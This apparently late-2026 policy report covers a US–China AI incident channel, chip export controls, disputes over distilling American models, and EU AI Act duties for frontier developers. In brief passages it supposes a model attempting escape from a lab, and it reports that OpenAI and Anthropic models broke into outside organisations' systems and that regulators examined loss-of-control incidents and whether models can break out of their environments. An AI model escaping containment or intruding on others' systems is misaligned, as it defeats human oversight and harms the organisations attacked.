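A report becomes believable when sending it would hurt a sender who was lying. Its details need not reveal much about the AI model. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive information. The addresses and passwords an intruder used would fit that description. A rule against asking for more than the victim needs to stop the incident would also make it harder to use the channel for spying.

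### Whether either side would use it

A government that has had an accident has to weigh embarrassment and the loss of some secrets against the danger of a misunderstanding. Let $C$ be the cost of admitting the accident, $q$ the chance that the other government would otherwise discover it and take it for an attack, and $H$ the harm from that mistake. Reporting is worthwhile when

$$qH > C.$$

In the power grid case $q$ is high and $H$ could be very large, so Washington would have good reason to report the accident even if it expected nothing from China in return. This makes the channel easier to sustain than a limit on development, since neither side has to trust the other to reciprocate.

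The same inequality implies that the channel probably won't carry reports of near misses. If a model tries to escape and the developer stops it inside the laboratory, $q$ is close to zero and the government has little reason to tell a rival. People worried about losing control of AI would most like these reports to be shared, because they reveal a danger before it does any damage. The governments would have to agree separately to exchange them, perhaps in the talks on testing that Bessent described.

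China's record with other emergency lines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had also suspended several military dialogues the previous August, in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House. It has withheld contact when relations were bad, which is when an emergency line is most useful. A promise to acknowledge every message within a fixed time would help, as would regular tests by technical staff. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a "habit of talking" before they face an emergency. The hourly messages on the Moscow hotline were one such habit.

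### Progress or only talk

Sceptics can point to how little the leaders promised. The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described Xi's visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The dialogue exists to exchange views and requires nobody to slow down, accept an inspection or publish anything. On the day of the September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI alone. Much also seems to depend on the two leaders personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the talks under Biden did not survive a change of president.

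In Geneva, the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed the risk of runaway AI. Since then, Xi has told an American president twice in two months that AI must remain under human control. He may mean control by the Communist Party as much as control over dangerous AI, and the statement doesn't commit him to anything. But Chinese officials will now find it harder to refuse to discuss the subject.

The stronger evidence is that Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety after the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. In 2024, the dispute over chips had helped to stop the talks after one round. Either Beijing no longer makes relief on chips a condition of talking about AI, or it finds the talks useful enough for other reasons to continue them. Both would make a third round more likely than a second one was after Geneva.

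The agreement is real diplomatic progress but, as far as the public record shows, has not yet made anyone safer. A government could reasonably keep its contact numbers and some procedures secret, but it has less reason to hide the definition of an incident, because companies need to know what to report. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if both governments named the responsible offices, told their developers what to report and tested the line.

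Even a perfect channel would do little to slow the AI race. It is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and both countries could use it while developing AI as fast as they can. Honest reports might eventually give each government some evidence of whether the other tells the truth, which would help in negotiating a limit, but this would take years and require some real accidents to report.

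The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably take up most of the meeting, because the tariff cuts are unfinished and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

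## Chip export controls and the dispute over copying American models

Export controls are government limits on selling or renting technology to foreign users. The United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and they were the main grievance Chinese officials brought to Geneva in 2024. American officials want the controls to preserve a lead over China, while the talks on AI are meant to reduce risks that both countries face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now leads the American side in the talks, and in November 2026 his department also helped write a rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips.

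### What Chinese companies may buy

The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department's default was to refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. It now decides case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify that the United States has enough supply, arrange for a third party in the United States to test the chips, and guard against improper remote use.

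Chinese companies have still ordered few H200s. According to AsiaOne, Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about both, Chinese developers are passing up a better chip than they can get at home.

Politics may explain part of this. In 2025 the Chinese authorities helped Huawei find customers by discouraging companies from buying the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip. The licence conditions may also put buyers off. Companies that could rent Blackwells in Malaysia had less reason to import H200s. The United States has now restricted those rentals, so a rise in H200 orders in 2027 would suggest that renting was a large part of the explanation.

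### What they may rent

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own and that stay outside China. It can rent time in a foreign data centre, send its code and data over the internet and download the finished model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of one such case, in which a company called Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba.

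The older rules dealt mainly with who received the chips. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But the same guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

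The new rule took effect on 19 November and concerns who uses the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

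The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H200s.}$$

Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take a little over a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold that California's SB 1047 would have set for training runs. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve some customers, but not enough in one place to train a large frontier model quickly. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which closes the most obvious loophole.

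The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely places for diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that American companies in these countries are exempt if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt too, which leaves much of China's ordinary internet business unaffected.

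| How a Chinese company might get American computing power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s | Licence, case by case |
| Buy Blackwells | Not available |
| Buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Licence, as since November 2023 |
| Rent from a foreign data centre above the threshold | Licence since 19 November |
| Rent below the threshold | No licence under the new rule |

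The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American domestic politics may explain the timing better than the summit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier over his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi.

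BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues export rules, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule (BIS, 2026). Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon put part of this policy into law. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes three bills on chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips, which might one day help to check compliance with a treaty. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

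Both chambers still had to vote on the final text. But the measures have a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because the administration doesn't license them anyway. Its main effect would be to prevent any president, until at least mid-2028, from offering Blackwell chips to China in return for anything, including a limit on dangerous AI.

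### How distillation works

Chinese developers have also kept up by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher":

1. The developer collects questions, often in an area where its own model is weak.
2. It puts them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code they contain.
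4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of one) of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10 percent, that token adds 2.3 to the total. At 80 percent, it adds only 0.2. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The calculation uses only the teacher's text, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent distillation.

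AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from November 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

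The student in that experiment was already a capable model that Alibaba had used a great deal of computing power to build. Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it doesn't replace that initial training or reproduce everything the teacher can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

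On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale and to companies that evade regional blocks and break the American developers' terms of use. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

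They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the document's sharpest point, because that figure had persuaded investors that a frontier model could be cheap to train.

Some details in the agencies' account don't fit together. They write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original V3 and R1. Perhaps DeepSeek used them for later versions. The list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These problems are a reason to treat the lists with caution, though they don't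 refute the charge of large-scale copying.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Their offer may have little effect, because the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and breaking a company's terms of use is normally a breach of contract rather than theft.

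Later that month, after Washington had threatened sanctions, Beijing called the threats baseless (*China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's commerce ministry added that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (*Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, CNA, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) partly supports this claim, reporting that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. But building on open models is not fully comparable to copying closed ones, because a developer that publishes a model's weights generally invites other people to build on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

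### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory calls distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, but the agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. They did not measure how much worse the models would have been without the copied data.

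A small set of well-chosen answers can matter a great deal in post-training, the stage that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Ten billion distilled tokens could therefore be important even though they would equal less than 0.1 percent of the about 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3.

A better test is what happens when American companies block distillation, and Z.AI provides an early case. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused a delay. This suggests that Z.AI does depend on distillation, though the evidence is one anonymous account. On 23 November, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said its new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI's engineers can also make progress on their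 own.

Later delays will be harder to interpret, because Washington restricted rented chips just as the American companies were improving their safeguards.

If the safeguards succeed, Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own research, so an American pause would do less to slow them.

### What the controls may cost Chinese developers

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its rented foreign computing power, according to The Business Times. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later.

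The effect on the gap is easy to estimate. Let $g$ be the gap in months on the day a new Chinese model comes out, and $T$ the number of months until the next one. The gap grows by a month every month in between, so on average it is

$$g + \frac{T}{2}.$$

K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If every Moonshot release closes the gap to two months, releasing every six months would give an average gap of five months and a maximum of eight. Releasing every twelve months would give an average of eight and a maximum of fourteen. Releases by other Chinese companies would reduce these figures, while weaker models would increase them. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

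The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gave a bleaker view of the companies' prospects. The rule may already have affected the market. The Business Times links to a report that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October.

But Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of foreign computing power, while the rule still lets companies rent below the threshold and lets the Commerce Department grant licences above it. The estimate also comes from unnamed people, and a Chinese company has some reason to exaggerate the damage if it hopes for relief.

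### Whether controls help or hurt an agreement

Supporters of controls can argue that they give American laboratories more time. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions, so three more months could make American AI safer. The laboratories would have to use that time for safety, though, and officials have given little sign that they intend this. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. That is a reason to preserve the lead rather than give up some of it to take precautions.

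The controls could also give Washington something to trade. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*. The exchange shows that export controls can produce trade concessions, but neither side promised anything about AI safety.

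The same episode shows that China can retaliate. It announced the rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect.

To get a safety agreement this way, Washington would have to tell Beijing what would earn relief. It has not done so publicly. It loosened the rules on the H200 in January 2026 and tightened those on rentals in November, but did not publicly tie either change to China's conduct on AI safety. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls follow American politics and that a concession on safety would therefore gain them nothing.

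The United States would do better to offer China rented computing power than chips, because it couldn't take chips back if China broke its promise. It could cut off a Chinese customer's access to chips in a Malaysian data centre by withdrawing the data centre's licence. China would keep any model it had already trained there, so the United States would still be taking a risk, but a smaller one. The November rule could therefore be useful in a negotiation, even though it was written to close a loophole.

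The opposing argument is that controls convince Beijing that safety talks are another means of containing China. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the talks have continued despite considerable pressure since then. Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York twelve days after the American agencies' advisory on distillation, and Xi raised AI safety in Shenzhen despite the remote-access rule.

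Beijing gives up little by talking, however. It would find a limit on training more powerful models much harder to accept, because China is behind. Freezing development in both countries at current levels would preserve an American lead that the export controls helped to create. Beijing would probably ask for chips before it agreed, and under the AI Overwatch Act the president couldn't offer the best ones. Bessent is probably right that competition need not affect an agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations, but it would affect an agreement to limit development.

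Controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. The scarcity of H200 orders fits this argument, and every restriction on Nvidia gives Huawei customers who can't buy from Nvidia. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan, seven years before the first broad American controls, so it would probably have built up the industry anyway. The controls have made the task more urgent, while related restrictions on chipmaking machines have made it harder. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, Washington will have less to offer in a negotiation, and a treaty that relies on tracking American chips will miss a growing share of the computing power it is meant to cover.

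That gives Washington a reason to bargain soon, but the politics are difficult for both governments. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Existing data centres need their licences approved by 17 February, and the Commerce Department's handling of their requests will be the first indication of whether it treats the new rule as a ban or as a restriction it can relax.

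## What the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

The European Union has power over American and Chinese AI developers because of its market of about 450 million people, and the EU AI Act sets conditions for selling AI there. The United States' power over Chinese developers comes from their need for American chips.

The Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) contains two largely separate sets of rules. One governs uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The other governs general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. The developer of a tool that screens job applicants will need a conformity assessment before selling it in Europe, but can usually do the assessment itself. A company can release a frontier model without a conformity assessment or anyone's approval. Critics often merge the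 two sets of rules, for instance by complaining about the conformity assessment as if it applied to all AI sold in Europe.

### The rules for uses

The dates below include the changes that the Digital Omnibus on AI made in July 2026.

| Rules | Examples of what they cover | In application from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
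| Prohibitions added in 2026 | AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by systems already on sale) |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, exams, policing, border control | 2 December 2027 |
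| High-risk products | AI safety components in lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI models | Documentation and copyright; safety duties for the most powerful | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The rules for high-risk systems are the most demanding. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check the training data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee it. Frontier developers usually don't have these duties themselves. If a software company builds a credit-scoring tool on a model from OpenAI, the software company is responsible for the tool, and OpenAI has to tell it enough about the model's abilities and limits for it to comply.

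### How the Act reaches foreign companies

The Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The EU regulates toys and cars the same way. Model providers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024).

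The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts publishing a model's weights for download as entering the EU market, so the Act can apply to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro even if no European pays for it. Enforcement would be harder in that case, because withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

The Act is much weaker on models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's non-binding *General FAQ* interprets the Act as covering internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. An American laboratory that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could probably stay outside the Act. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore largely fails to cover the uses of AI that most worry the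 American and Chinese governments.

### What every model provider has to do

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for the provider of such a model:

- It keeps technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and gives this to the authorities on request.
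- It gives companies that build on the model the information they need.
- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most powerful. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

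These demands are modest for a large company. The published summary of training data is probably the most sensitive, because copyright owners can use it to look for their own work and competitors can learn something about what the developer used.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

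A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

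Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Act would therefore not presume systemic risk in V3, the base for the R1 model that alarmed American politicians in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had criticised the threshold in California's SB 1047 because it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

The Act partly addresses this, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results, the number of users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. The Commission can also change the threshold. A company whose model is above the $10^{25}$ threshold can try to show that the model lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines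 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*). This duty can arise before training is finished, because developers plan large runs well in advance. The company can continue training after it notifies the Commission.

### What the most powerful models add

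The provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on the website of an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk:

- It evaluates the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.
- It assesses and reduces systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
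- It tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises models.
- It protects the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Like the American and Chinese rules, these duties set no limit on a model's capabilities. They also impose no waiting period, unlike the 45 days of access in Senator Mark Warner's bill. The Act should therefore delay a careful developer by little more than the time needed to write the documents. It would delay a developer that skips tests for longer, as it is designed to do.

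### The Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate" risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that fills many of these gaps. The Commission published it in July 2025, and most of the leading American developers signed it. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models.

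Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They also look for others that a particular model might pose. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a framework that sets out, in advance, what level of each risk it will accept.
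2. It tests the model and estimates the risks, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators.
3. It adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with the level it set.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.
5. It gives the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and keeps watching for problems afterwards.

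The fourth step comes closer to limiting frontier development than anything else in the American, Chinese or European rules now in force. But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. A company that fears a competitor close behind it has a reason to set that level high, much as the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model cut their precautions.

The Code also sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident. A company has two days if its model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. These deadlines are reasonable for reports to a regulator but, like those in SB 53, too long for the US–China incident channel.

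Signing the Code does not prove that a company obeys the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Signing still has practical advantages. A signatory can point to the Code to show how it complies, while a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

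### What the AI Office can do

Model providers had a year of duties without penalties. CMS explains that the EU delayed fines on them for a year so that they could adapt. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use four kinds of power, mostly through the AI Office:

- **Information.** It can demand documents and answers from a provider.
- **Evaluation.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through the company's interface or to the source code.
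- **Measures.** It can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fines.** It can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, or that refuses any of the above.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that a company withdraw a model, so the company could refuse and be fined. Before requesting the milder step of reducing a risk, the Commission has to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

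A panel of independent scientists can, by a simple majority, issue an alert about a model, which lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, just after the powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

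The AI Office may have more trouble getting staff than legal powers. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 have to judge the safety work of American and Chinese companies that can pay researchers far more. The Digital Omnibus calls for "adequate" resources, including permanent technical experts, but gives no figure.

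### How large the fines can be

Each fine has two ceilings, a sum in euros and a share of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher one applies. The table uses Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year.

| Breach | Ceiling | Microsoft's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | $19.7 billion |
| Most duties for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | $8.5 billion |
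| Duties of a model provider | €15 million or 3% | $8.5 billion |
| Misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | $2.8 billion |

The 7 percent ceiling on fines in Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, applies only to prohibited practices such as social scoring, though it often appears in descriptions of what the Act could cost American laboratories. A company that neglects the safety of a frontier model faces the 3 percent ceiling in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same ceiling applies to a model provider that gives the Commission misleading answers, but the ceiling for misleading answers about an AI system is 1 percent.

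The €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. It would matter most for a young laboratory with a powerful model and few sales.

Actual fines are likely to be much lower than the ceilings. The Commission has to make them proportionate, hear the company first and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. In 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue. The fine was a little over 1 percent of Meta's revenue the year before. The same share of Microsoft's revenue would be about $3 billion, which is still enough to justify a large safety department.

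### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had hoped to agree in late April 2026. A dispute about the Act's overlap with product-safety laws delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and they reached a deal on 7 May. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

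The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the machinery law, and softened a duty to train staff about AI. But it made the Act stricter in one respect, by adding the two prohibitions on sexual images.

The Omnibus hardly changed the rules for models. It amended only one paragraph of the chapter that contains them, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through a formal legal act. It did not change the $10^{25}$ threshold, the duties of providers, the 3 percent ceiling or the August 2026 start of enforcement, so the EU did not delay the AI Act for frontier models.

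The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which would include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU, take a non-compliant system off the market and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $39 million. It can use these powers only to enforce the rules on AI systems, not simply because it thinks a model is too capable.

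### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The official reasons for the delay, given in the Omnibus, are that the technical standards were late and that several governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. Standards translate a broad legal duty, such as accuracy, into tests that an engineer can carry out, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies were due to finish them in 2025 but did not. Both reasons are easy to check independently. The Commission's original proposal also supports them, because it would have started the high-risk rules soon after the standards and other guidance were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible ones.

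Late standards explain only part of the Omnibus, because they gave lawmakers no reason to relax the duty to train staff or to treat machinery separately. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause of the rules for both high-risk systems and GPAI models. The Commission refused at first, but four months later it proposed a delay for high-risk systems. This is good evidence that industry influenced the Omnibus, though the companies got only part of what they wanted. The separate treatment of machinery helps European manufacturers far more than American AI laboratories.

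Fear of falling behind the United States and China made European politicians more receptive to these requests. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. A year later, he called for a pause of the high-risk rules. The Omnibus mentions competitiveness and innovation. Lawmakers relaxed the rules for hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use AI, but not the rules for models, which bind Mistral as well as its American competitors. They were apparently less worried about losing the race to build frontier models than about European businesses adopting AI too slowly or at too great a cost.

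The United States did put pressure on the EU, but the evidence that this caused the delay is weaker. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and President Trump threatened tariffs that August over digital rules that affect American companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration. American companies that sell hiring or credit software do benefit from the delay. But the EU kept the model rules, which fall most heavily on American laboratories, and began to enforce them on time. Those rules would have been an obvious target if the American government had dictated the changes. American pressure probably strengthened the case for delay, but the standards were already late and European companies were already arguing for a postponement.

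### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its new powers, the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies. By 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two companies that had to explain how their models had broken into outside organisations' systems that summer.

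Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said they included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These subjects closely match the Code's safety chapter, so signatories should have had much of the requested information on file.

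Virkkunen discussed the requests with the scientific panel at a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission had called it to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*). The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who disputes that China is racing to superintelligence.

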